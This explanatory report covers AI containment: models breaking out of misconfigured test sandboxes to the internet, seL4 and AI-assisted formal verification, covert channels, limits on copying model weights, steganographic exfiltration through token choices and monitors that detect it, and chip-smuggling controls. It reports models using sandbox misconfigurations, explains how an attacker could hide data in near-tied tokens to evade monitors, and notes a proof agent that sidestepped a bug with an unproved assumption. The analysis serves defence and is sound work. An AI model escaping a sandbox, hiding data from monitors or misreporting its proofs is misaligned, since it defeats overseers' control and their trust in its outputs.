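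Unexpected internet access is much easier to detect than an attack that has gone too far. Judging an attack requires knowledge of the exercise, but in a sealed environment any successful connection to an outside address is a fault, whatever the model is using it for. A simple network rule can detect the connection without any analysis of the model's reasoning. The rule doesn't block the connection, though, and some data may already have left before the rule detects it.

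### Relying on one layer

Anthropic admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. One weakness of such structural safeguards is that a sealed environment and an open one look the same as long as the tests run normally. If Irregular had blocked a connection that the exercise needed, the test would have failed and somebody would have complained within hours. Instead, it left open a connection that should have been closed, and the tests kept producing results. An environment that is open unless somebody closes it lacks the advantage that Saltzer and Schroeder saw in refusing access by default.

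The admission also supports their worry that designers may place too much trust in a mechanism that looks impossible to defeat. Because Anthropic and Irregular believed that the environment had no internet connection, they had less reason to monitor its outgoing traffic. The mistake was not unusual. When Anthropic reviewed its internal tests, it found that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, although none led to harm outside the sandbox.

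But the incidents give little support to the alternatives. Anthropic's September assessment concludes that they would not have happened if the isolation had been as intended. Closing the connection would have stopped all four models without anyone needing replays or studies of their internal states to work out what they believed. The models had safety training in every run, and it did not prevent any of the break-ins.

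Anthropic's remedy is to add layers, and the benefit depends on whether those layers fail independently. If each of two barriers is open by mistake in one test out of 100, and the mistakes are independent, both are open in one test out of 10,000. But the second barrier adds nothing if both companies configure their barriers based on the same misunderstanding. A second barrier therefore helps most when different people set it up and test it separately, for example when the network's owner blocks outbound traffic regardless of the evaluator's settings.

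### Reviewers and regulators

The accounts of these incidents come mainly from the organisations responsible for them. In September, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents. The agreement allows METR to read transcripts from outside the period in question and Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR. It runs for eight weeks initially and can be extended. OpenAI and the UK institute also arranged to work with METR to review their own cases.

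In a separate METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on a report that Anthropic had written in August. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models' misalignment was low, as Anthropic had said, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards or training. Limited abilities offer no lasting protection, since each new model is likely to be more capable than the last.

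Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October, alongside a separate report from the institute. By then, open internet access was no longer standard in the institute's hacking tests.

The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. Bloomberg reported in early December that formal investigations could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

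The Act exempts research activities, and both companies' models reached the internet during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. If the exemption covers such tests, their isolation under the Act will depend on voluntary commitments like those Anthropic has requested from its partners.

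## seL4 and proposals for containment with mathematical proof

Tests can uncover a flaw like the one in OpenAI's package program, but a program that passes them may still have others. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program always meets a written specification. A tester checking a function that adds two 64-bit numbers could try a billion pairs and still leave almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible pairs (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) untried. A proof covers every pair, as Pythagoras's theorem covers every right-angled triangle without anyone measuring them.

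The best-known verified system is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel controls the hardware and decides which programs may use which memory, so a program that exploits a flaw in the kernel can break out of its sandbox. Heiser (2026) estimates in *seL4* that mainstream operating systems, with tens of millions of lines of code, contain thousands of faults. seL4 has only about 10,000 lines because it leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs, which it isolates from one another.

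### How the proof works

1. The developers write a specification that describes mathematically what each request to the kernel does, such as which parts of memory it may change.
2. They translate the kernel's C code into the same mathematical language.
3. They prove that the specification allows everything the code can do.
4. A proof checker, a program that applies only the basic rules of logic, goes through every step.

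For some processors, a separate tool also proves that the machine code matches the C, so a faulty compiler can't undo the result. If each name below stands for the set of all the things that version of the kernel can do, the result is a chain:

machine code ⊆ C code ⊆ specification

Anything the specification rules out is therefore impossible for the machine code too. The seL4 team then proved security properties of the specification. *Integrity* means a program can't change data without authorisation, and *confidentiality* means it can't learn information without authorisation. Programs hold their authorisation as capabilities, the unforgeable tokens described earlier.

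The original kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, a language close to the processor's own instructions. Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed it, says it verified 7,500 lines of the C with a 200,000-line proof, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. Designing, building and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years. Heiser puts the correctness proof alone at 11 person-years and says the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as large would take about four times the work.

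By its own account, the seL4 project has had no functional-correctness defects in the kernel's verified code since it finished proving that code correct in 2009, but has found small defects in every class of unverified code over the same period. Careful programming alone can't easily explain the difference, since the same project produced both kinds of code.

### What the proof leaves out

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the parts of the trusted computing base that the proof doesn't cover. The main ones are:

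| Outside the proof | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors | The kernel mishandles a switch between programs |
| About 1,200 lines of boot code | The kernel starts in a state the proof doesn't cover |
| The hardware | A faulty chip, or one that somebody has tampered with, changes the memory |
| Devices that access memory directly | A network card overwrites part of the kernel |
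| Timing | A program works out another's secrets from how long operations take |

The proof also applies only to a single processor core so far, while most servers have dozens.

Someone must also configure the system correctly, because the kernel enforces whatever permissions it is given, even if they are wrong. A verified kernel would have allowed the accidental internet connection in Anthropic's test environments, just as it would have allowed an intended one.

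### The confinement problem

A company that uses an outside supplier's payroll program has to let the program read salaries, but wants to be sure that it can't send them to the supplier. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) calls this the problem of *confinement*, which means running a program so that it can't transmit information to anyone except its caller.

Besides obvious leaks, such as copying the salaries to a temporary file, Lampson also listed less obvious ones. On some systems, one program can't write to a file while another is reading it. The payroll program, with only permission to read, can open a file to signal a 1 and close it to signal a 0, while an accomplice outside keeps trying to write to the same file and notes when the attempt fails. The payroll program could also vary how heavily it uses the processor, and the accomplice could pick up the signal by timing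 its own work.

A route like this, which nobody designed for communication, is a *covert channel*. Even a very slow one can matter. At one bit per second, a day's leak comes to:

1 bit/s × 86,400 s = 86,400 bits = 10,800 bytes

That is roughly 1,800 words of plain English text, or 337 encryption keys of 256 bits each. The first key would take just over four minutes, but a terabyte of model weights would take about 250,000 years.

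Detective safeguards are especially weak here because, as Lampson noted, a leak of confidential data generally leaves no sign that it has happened.

### Why confidentiality is harder than integrity

To guarantee integrity, a kernel has to control every route by which a program can change memory, and the hardware provides a limited number of these. To guarantee confidentiality, it has to control everything a program does that another program could observe, including how fast it runs. For example, if two programs share a processor's cache (a small, fast memory), one can signal to the other by filling the cache or leaving it alone, and the other can tell which by timing its own work. The seL4 project acknowledges that its hardware model doesn't include every such channel. Its confidentiality proof covers information stored in the kernel but not timing.

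The chain of subsets above is also not enough to establish confidentiality. A breach of integrity shows up in a single run of a program, as a change that should not have happened, but confidentiality involves comparing runs with different secrets, because an outsider must see the same thing whichever secret the program holds. If a specification lets a program send either 0 or 1, without any rule about which, then a program that always sends the next bit of a secret key meets the specification.

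Progress on confidentiality has been slower as a result. The seL4 Foundation announced in 2026 that the company Proofcraft had completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, which followed the proofs of correctness and integrity. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes work on *time protection*, which would prevent timing channels between separate parts of a system. The researchers have evaluated mechanisms for it but are still working on the proofs.

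### Larger proposals

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose extending formal verification from kernels to AI systems and the machinery they could misuse. They argue that even a superintelligent system can't do what is provably impossible, and can't prove a false theorem. Finding a proof may be extremely hard, but a small, simple program can check it. People could therefore accept a proof from an AI system they don't trust.

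Their plan relies on *proof-carrying code*, an idea from the computer scientist George Necula. Each program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Special hardware would refuse to run any program without a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine terrorists using AI to design a virus, make it and spread it by drone. The design software, the AI chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the plot could fail at any stage.

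They doubt that anyone could easily verify a large neural network directly. Instead, AI would discover useful methods and rewrite them as ordinary code with a proof. People would keep control of the specification, and AI would help them make it complete.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a broader framework, which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has supported through its Safeguarded AI programme. It has three parts. Suppose an AI system controls the cooling in a server room:

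- The *safety specification* states which outcomes are acceptable. Here, the room must never get hotter than 50°C.
- The *world model* describes how actions affect the world. With the cooling off, the temperature rises by at most 2°C a minute.
- The *verifier* checks the system's plans against the other two parts. If the room is at 25°C and the AI system wants to turn the cooling off for ten minutes, the worst case is 45°C, so the plan passes. If the room is at 35°C, the worst case is 55°C, and the verifier rejects it.

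The verifier doesn't need information about why the AI system proposed the plan or whether the system has harmful aims. The world model can also be quite crude, as long as it never underestimates how fast the room heats up.

If it does underestimate, the proof is worth much less. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan that passes the verifier will meet the specification for n steps with a probability of at least:

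(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of error, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is 99.9%. At one in a thousand, it drops to about 37%, even though the proof contains no mistake.

Dalrymple and colleagues also grade each part by how much safety it would provide. Specifications range from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every situation. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, where the proof is short enough for people to read and check. They consider a level 8 verifier the minimum for a strong guarantee and place ad hoc testing at level 1.

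### Whether the world fits into a proof

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to show that the Perseverance Mars lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but this didn't prove that the lander would land safely. Dickson cites figures suggesting that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

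Dickson also argues that the most worrying harms are too complex to model. Predicting exactly how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Misinformation may be even harder to model, because a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar complaint about biology in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, though the talk supports using AI to build verified software.

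Nora Ammann, who worked on the guaranteed safe AI framework, answers both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann points out that a cautious model can be reliable without being exact, as with the 2°C limit in the server room. For a virus, Ammann suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, and refusing to make it if one could. This rule would also block some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that the full scheme is beyond current abilities.

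The proposal avoids simulating a whole body by checking a narrower property. For example, the check would let through a virus that can't enter human cells, even if it could destroy a wheat crop.

Ammann would also compare sensor readings with the world model's predictions while the system runs, and switch to a more cautious controller if they differ. This is a detective safeguard, although comparing a measured temperature with a predicted one is much easier than judging an agent's intentions.

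An AI system with several acceptable plans could also use its choice among them as a covert channel. With 1,024 acceptable plans, each choice could carry log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

Ammann concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, since natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify what is safe. It works better for electrical grids and supply chains, whose behaviour people understand fairly well. The two articles therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend starting with narrow guarantees, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that can't make particular pathogens. Dickson's objections are much stronger against a proof that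 an AI system will never cause harm than against these narrow guarantees.

### What cheap proof changes

Even a narrow proof took 11 person-years for a few thousand lines of code, so very few organisations could afford one. AI has quickly changed this. In September 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of AI agents had written in 11 days. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching.

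| | seL4, original proof | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified code | 7,500 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | About 1.6 million lines, including generated files |
| Work | 11 person-years | 102 days for two researchers and their agents |
| Boot code and assembly | Not covered | Covered |
| Multiple processor cores | Not covered | Covered |
| Confidentiality | Proved later, except for timing | Not covered |

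The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not including rented servers. The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' advantage, because Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on research that came after the original seL4 proof. Still, they verified an existing system not designed for verification, and found 11 bugs in it. When they changed the code, the agents typically repaired the proofs in about 35 minutes. That may matter as much as the initial cost, since most software changes constantly.

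The xv6 proof also covers a sandbox for running unverified programs. A hostile program in the sandbox can't corrupt the kernel or change any files except those it receives already open. An agent's sandbox needs this kind of guarantee. The proof doesn't rule out leaks between programs, though, and the verified machine has a disk and a text console but no network connection.

Proofs about seL4 are also starting to take less human effort. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes an AI system that proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. At the seL4 Summit (2025), Gerwin Klein of Proofcraft reported that the share of Arm platforms with a verified version of the kernel had risen from 13% to 90% in a year. One new platform needed no work from proof engineers.

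These results suggest a practical design for containing agents. seL4 can run an ordinary Linux system inside a virtual machine and give it a single channel to the outside, through a small filter. Flaws in Linux, however many, would not weaken that boundary. The filter would have to be correct, but it could be short. Heiser describes an operating system built on seL4 in which most components, including those that share a network card between programs, have fewer than 500 lines of code. Early trials suggest that automated tools can verify components of this size.

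### Deciding what to prove

Kaashoek and Zeldovich still had to type about 160,000 words of prompts. They found the agents good at writing proofs but poor at choosing the concepts to build them from. One agent failed to spot a bug in the kernel and got around it by changing the code and adding an unproved assumption.

Near the end of the project, the two researchers asked an agent to archive the notes on finished work and learned that their theorem about surviving power cuts was empty. The theorem assumed that the computer restarted each time with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it did not cover files that a user had saved. The proof checker had accepted it because the proof was valid. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full.

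The command that stops a running program had a different kind of mistake. xv6 numbers its programs, and a request to stop program 0, which doesn't exist, caused the system to kill some future program as soon as that program started. This broke none of the kernel's internal rules. The researchers found it because they had to write down exactly what the command did, and the description looked odd. If they had accepted that description as the specification, the proof would have succeeded.

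They also had to check their model of the computer. When they ran 77 tests on the model and on other implementations of the hardware, they found 35 differences. For example, their model's disk always handled requests in order, while the disk in a widely used emulator sometimes didn't. Dickson's objection therefore applies even to a proof about a small computer. But tests can reveal mistakes in a model of something as simple as a disk much more easily than in a model of a human body or a society.

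Proofs that are easy to produce greatly reduce the amount of material people have to judge, but they don't remove human judgment. A reader can trust the main xv6 theorem without reading the 1.6 million lines of proof. The reader still has to trust the proof checker and the standard description of the processor, and to understand about 4,600 lines of definitions that give the theorem its meaning.

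In AI containment, the most promising targets for proof are components whose job is easy to state. OpenAI's package program had to fetch approved software and make no other connection. A proof of that property would have ruled out any flaw in the program's code that let a model connect elsewhere. CaMeL's interpreter, which enforces rules about where data may go, is another good candidate. Neither proof would show that the approved software is harmless or that the rules are wise. A daily cap on the bytes leaving a network is even easier to specify, because the filter only has to count them.

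## Limits on copying model weights out of a data centre

A cap on the bytes leaving a network is well suited to protecting *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model and one of the most valuable things an AI company owns. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why a model's weights are easier to guard than a company's other secrets. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and few tasks require anyone to read them in full. Customers need only the model's replies, and most researchers need only the results of running or adjusting it. The model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, is small enough for an engineer to memorise.

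Size matters because copying takes time:

time to copy = size of the weights ÷ rate at which data can leave

One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, which takes about 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. A security team that checked its alarms once a day could find a theft at the faster rate already finished, but a theft at the slower rate would be only about 1% complete.

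The cap has to apply to the data centre's total outgoing traffic. If an attacker controls 10,000 servers and each may send 1 megabit per second, together they can send 10 gigabits per second, and the theft takes 13 minutes again. The attacker can also round the weights before sending them. Storing each one in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut the 93 days to 23, though it would reduce the model's quality somewhat.

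### Anthropic's controls

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes an early version of such a cap. Anthropic grades its safeguards by level and first applied the third, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The security measures included more than 100 new controls. Many followed established practice at other companies, but Anthropic considered its *egress bandwidth controls* more unusual. These restrict how fast data can flow out of the environments that hold the weights.

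Anthropic called the 2025 limits preliminary and expected them eventually to become so low that stealing the weights "before being detected is very difficult". Under that plan, the cap only slows the thief. Although the cap itself is structural, the protection still depends on somebody or something noticing the unusual traffic and blocking it. As a side benefit, introducing the limits required Anthropic to work out what data was leaving its systems.

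Another ASL-3 control is *two-party authorisation*. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access expires automatically. This stops an employee who acts alone or an attacker who has hijacked one account, but not two people working together or one person who gives a plausible false reason to a colleague too busy to check it. After the colleague approves, other controls have to limit what the employee can copy.

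Anthropic did not design ASL-3 to stop government hackers who target the company specifically, or "sophisticated insiders", whom it defined as people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. Those insiders include employees who go through two-party authorisation. The control makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic did not claim that its defences would stop a determined insider.

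By August 2026 Anthropic had also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. This stops a hijacked server from connecting to an unapproved address, but data can still leave through an approved one, as it did in Cowork. The company also reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. This leaves fewer accounts worth stealing, but it doesn't slow a thief who already has a working one. As part of the wider security effort, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features.

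### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and defined five security levels according to the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. The table gives examples of what each adds.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures | Effect on a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
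| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights; a log of who accessed them | Encryption stops a thief who lacks the key; the log only reveals access |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers; hardware keys for staff | Stops theft using a lost laptop or a password typed into a fake page |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets people use the weights without reading them; approval by several people | Stops direct copying and people acting alone |
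| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on the output rate | Slows copying |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use | Stops copying over an outside connection |

The SL3 software is harder to design than it may seem, because an attacker can copy the whole model by repeatedly calling a function that returns only one weight at a time.

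The experts largely agreed on the first two security levels but disagreed more about the higher ones. Some considered output limits an extremely useful way to prevent theft with little disruption to legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously disruptive. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few tens at most. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

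### Planning for the highest level

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip features.

The design uses an *air-gapped* network, which has no connection to outside networks. Programs that need direct access to the weights run in smaller isolated areas of it called *weight enclaves*. Hardware at the boundary of each enclave caps the rate at which data can leave. The cap is supposed to prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected" by making the weights take too long to copy to be worthwhile. Anthropic's 2025 controls instead gave defenders time to respond.

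How long copying the weights must take depends on how quickly a stolen model loses its value. A two-year delay may protect a model that newer ones will soon surpass, but not one that can still help somebody build a weapon. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set a specific limit. Their approach also requires the weights to be much larger than the output that must be sent for legitimate work. To reduce that output, they suggest removing a model's reasoning from its replies before the replies leave the enclave, or sending only the combined results of an experiment.

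Larger transfers must leave on encrypted physical media, such as disks. Two people must authorise sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one must be a custodian with the highest level of vetting. A company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between them, so that neither can act alone. But they can still release the weights together, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

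The restrictions would also make some work much harder. A company that trains one model at several sites might have to carry disks between them every day, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be infeasible.

A network with no outside connection can't run a public chatbot, so the draft is mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research, which might gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Many of the same barriers would also hinder a model that tried to copy itself out, although this version has no measures specifically for that.

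RAND groups OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a document that matches a model's abilities and risks to safety requirements. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Google DeepMind's former one and several Anthropic employees contributed to the SL5 draft. Their contributions do not imply that they endorse the whole draft, and do not commit any of the three companies to an isolated network or a particular bandwidth limit.

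In its 2025 report, Anthropic wrote that air-gapped networks might eventually be necessary. On 5 May 2026, it wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of its safety goals, that early discussions had made it sceptical that such networks were feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive. It postponed the first phase of its study of these networks from May to September so that staff could work on broader security improvements.

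By 19 October, Anthropic had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and planned to deploy *inference* systems, which run a model to produce replies, in isolated environments "in the near future". It had concentrated mostly on measuring how much the restrictions would reduce productivity, rather than on physical security to match. The prototype was therefore more a test of whether staff could work under the restrictions than of whether the network could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

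### When ordinary replies carry the weights

A company that sells access to a model has to let replies leave the data centre. An attacker who controls an inference server can read the weights without a second person's approval, because the server already holds them.

A service that produces a million tokens a second, at two bytes each, sends out 2 megabytes a second, or a terabyte in just under six days. A bandwidth cap that made copying a terabyte take a year would limit the service to about 16,000 tokens a second.

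Customers would notice if the service sent them encoded weights instead of answers, so an attacker would have to hide the data in ordinary text. This technique, called *steganography*, creates a covert channel. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the server then picks one partly at random. If "big" and "large" are both plausible, a hijacked server can choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. An accomplice posing as a customer can collect the replies and decode them.

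*Inference verification* takes away most of this freedom by checking that replies came from the stated model, running as it should. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use the fact that the server's choices are not truly random. They come from a *seed*, a starting number, so the same model, prompt and seed should produce the same reply. The check has four steps:

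1. A secure log records each prompt, reply and seed, and which version of the model was running.
2. A separate, trusted server selects a random sample of these replies.
3. It runs the model on each prompt and reply, and compares every token with the one the seed should have produced.
4. The security team investigates any large differences.

The trusted server can check all the tokens in a finished reply in one pass, which is several times more efficient than writing the reply again.

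Even honest replies don't match perfectly, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one wins. An attacker can hide data in these near-ties. If the checker would accept A different tokens at some position, the attacker can send at most this much information there:

log₂ A bits

An attacker can send 0 bits where only one token is acceptable and 1 bit where two are. In the experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, about 2% of positions had more than one plausible token. If each of those had two options, the attacker could send an average of 0.02 bits per token, compared with 16 bits if they could choose any two bytes.

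On one model with 30 billion parameters, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the information in the replies. For a one-terabyte model that sends out about a terabyte of text a day, this would mean a theft takes more than 200 days instead of about one. With the same reduction, the theft in the earlier example would take about three years instead of six days.

These results assume that the trusted server and its logs are secure, that the attacker can't predict which replies the server will check, and that there is no other way to get data out, such as a timing channel. The method also doesn't detect secrets that a model reveals as part of its normal behaviour, because the trusted server would run the same model and get a matching reply.

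Rinberg and colleagues stress that their scheme detects theft but does not prevent it. A thief who wants to stay hidden has to work slowly, but one who doesn't mind being caught can send data at full speed until somebody intervenes. They suggest that a company could also hold back replies that fail the check and generate them again. Applying this to every reply would put a structural limit on the hidden channel, but the company would have to check all its traffic instead of a sample, and customers would have to wait for each check to finish.

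### Catching a patient thief

Alarms are difficult to set because small differences are common, and an alarm for every mismatch would often go off for honest replies. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested four models and found at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of honest replies, depending on the model.

The monitor combines evidence from many replies. It keeps several running scores, each for mismatches of a different severity, and averages them. The average starts at 1 and rises when serious mismatches occur more often than in a sample of honest traffic. If the traffic remains honest, the average has an expected value of no more than 1, however long the monitor runs. The probability that it ever reaches the alarm threshold of 200 is therefore at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%. Allowing another 0.5% for an unrepresentative sample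 gives at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. This guarantee no longer holds if the prompts or the software change so much that the sample no longer represents honest traffic.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues simulated two kinds of attacker. The first did not know the seeds, and the monitor caught it in every trial, typically after 6 to 14 replies. The second knew the seeds and hid data only in near-ties. On the model Qwen3-32B, the monitor always caught this attacker when it hid 0.026 bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor never caught it within 250 replies, even at 0.030 bits per token, because that model's honest replies contained more of the same kind of mismatch.

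Stealing a terabyte at 0.030 bits per token would take more than eight years through a service that produces a million tokens a second. But stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or roughly thirty replies. Companies therefore need to keep keys and passwords off inference servers wherever possible.

An Anthropic employee co-wrote both papers, and by October 2026 Anthropic had a prototype running on its production systems. The prototype checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic first called the project "provable inference" but adopted the broader name because there are several ways to gain confidence in the outputs.

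While building the prototype, Anthropic also began signing all its internal token traffic, which has exposed one rare, harmless fault. But as with hardware-bound credentials, an attacker who controls a server that holds the signing key can make the server sign altered tokens. Anthropic's update does not give an error rate for the prototype or an estimate of how much hidden data could still get through.

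### Small secrets and published models

Bandwidth limits do very little to protect small secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) examines the methods and know-how that improve AI systems. These exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories, and someone can reveal some of them in a brief conversation. A 10-kilobyte description of a training method would pass through a 1-megabit-per-second cap in less than a tenth of a second.

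The limits also can't protect *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. RAND notes that securing particular copies has no value after publication. Developers can't recall the copies others have made, so they have to decide before publishing whether to restrict access. RAND recommends basing that decision on whether the model's risks justify it.

A cap on copying out a closed model's weights provides less protection if somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model, because a thief then has much less reason to spend months stealing the closed one. Whoever obtains a copy still needs computing hardware to run it, but RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

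## The Chip Security Act and checks on where AI chips are

*Compute governance* is the attempt to control who can build and use advanced AI by controlling the chips it runs on. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of these chips.

Chips suit the purpose because a regulator can count them. Unlike a file, which a thief can copy while leaving the original in place, a chip that turns up in Shenzhen is missing from somewhere else. Chips also cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). Very few companies can make them. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, made over 90% of advanced chips as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

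A shortage of chips limits a developer even if no one notices what it is planning. But it limits only developers who can't get chips, and the US government relies largely on paperwork and inspectors to keep chips from buyers it has barred.

### How smugglers get past the paperwork

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles the licences. It also looks for *diversion*, meaning chips going somewhere the licence doesn't allow. It searches trade and licensing data, follows up intelligence and tips from industry, and sends people to check on buyers overseas.

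Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that US officers have little chance to intercept shipments of AI chips, because US companies design most of the chips sold abroad but factories in other countries make them. He added that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller on its way to the user, and that it can go missing at each sale.

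Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Such estimates are very uncertain because researchers must extrapolate from known cases. Suppose investigators know of 50,000 smuggled chips. The true number is 100,000 if they have found half of them and 500,000 if they have found a tenth.

AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through a single Indian pharmaceutical company within six months. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, traced routes into China that were still active in September, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

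Site visits don't always reveal where chips are. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, a buyer can show inspectors replica servers that don't work while the real chips run somewhere else. US authorities have also hidden location trackers in shipments they considered risky, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), but a tracker in a crate can't follow the chips once they're unpacked.

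### Timing a signed reply

*Ping-based location verification* asks the chip itself. A ping is a short message that a computer sends to another one to see how quickly it answers. The method works roughly like this:

1. At the factory, the chipmaker puts a private key in each chip and records the matching public key.
2. A *landmark server*, a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
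3. The chip signs the number, much as a security key signs a login challenge, and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock, checks the signature, and works out the greatest distance the chip could be from it.

The last step needs only the speed of light, c, and the time t that the round trip took:

distance ≤ c × t ÷ 2

Suppose the reply takes 10 milliseconds. Light travels about 300,000 km per second, so the signal can have covered at most 3,000 km there and back, which puts the chip within 1,500 km of the server. Light travels about a third more slowly through glass fibre, so the limit is about 1,000 km if the signal went by fibre. The larger figure is safer for a regulator to use, because a smuggler might have a radio link.

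Now suppose a company in Singapore buys the chip and secretly ships it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. Even at the speed of light, the round trip between a landmark server in Singapore and the chip takes at least 17 milliseconds, so better equipment can't get the response time down to 10.

The smuggler can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away. Mulligan (2025), in *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, explains that a delay widens the area where the chip might be, which is itself a warning sign. Network congestion has the same effect and can turn a 10-millisecond reply into a 30-millisecond one, so a slow reply proves very little about where the chip is, even though a fast one is strong evidence that it is nearby.

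This suits export controls because the regulator rarely needs the chip's exact position. CNAS, a think tank that recommended the method after studying chip smuggling, wants chip owners to be able to prove that their chips are *not* in China (CNAS 2025). GPS gives a much more precise position but is much easier to fake, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

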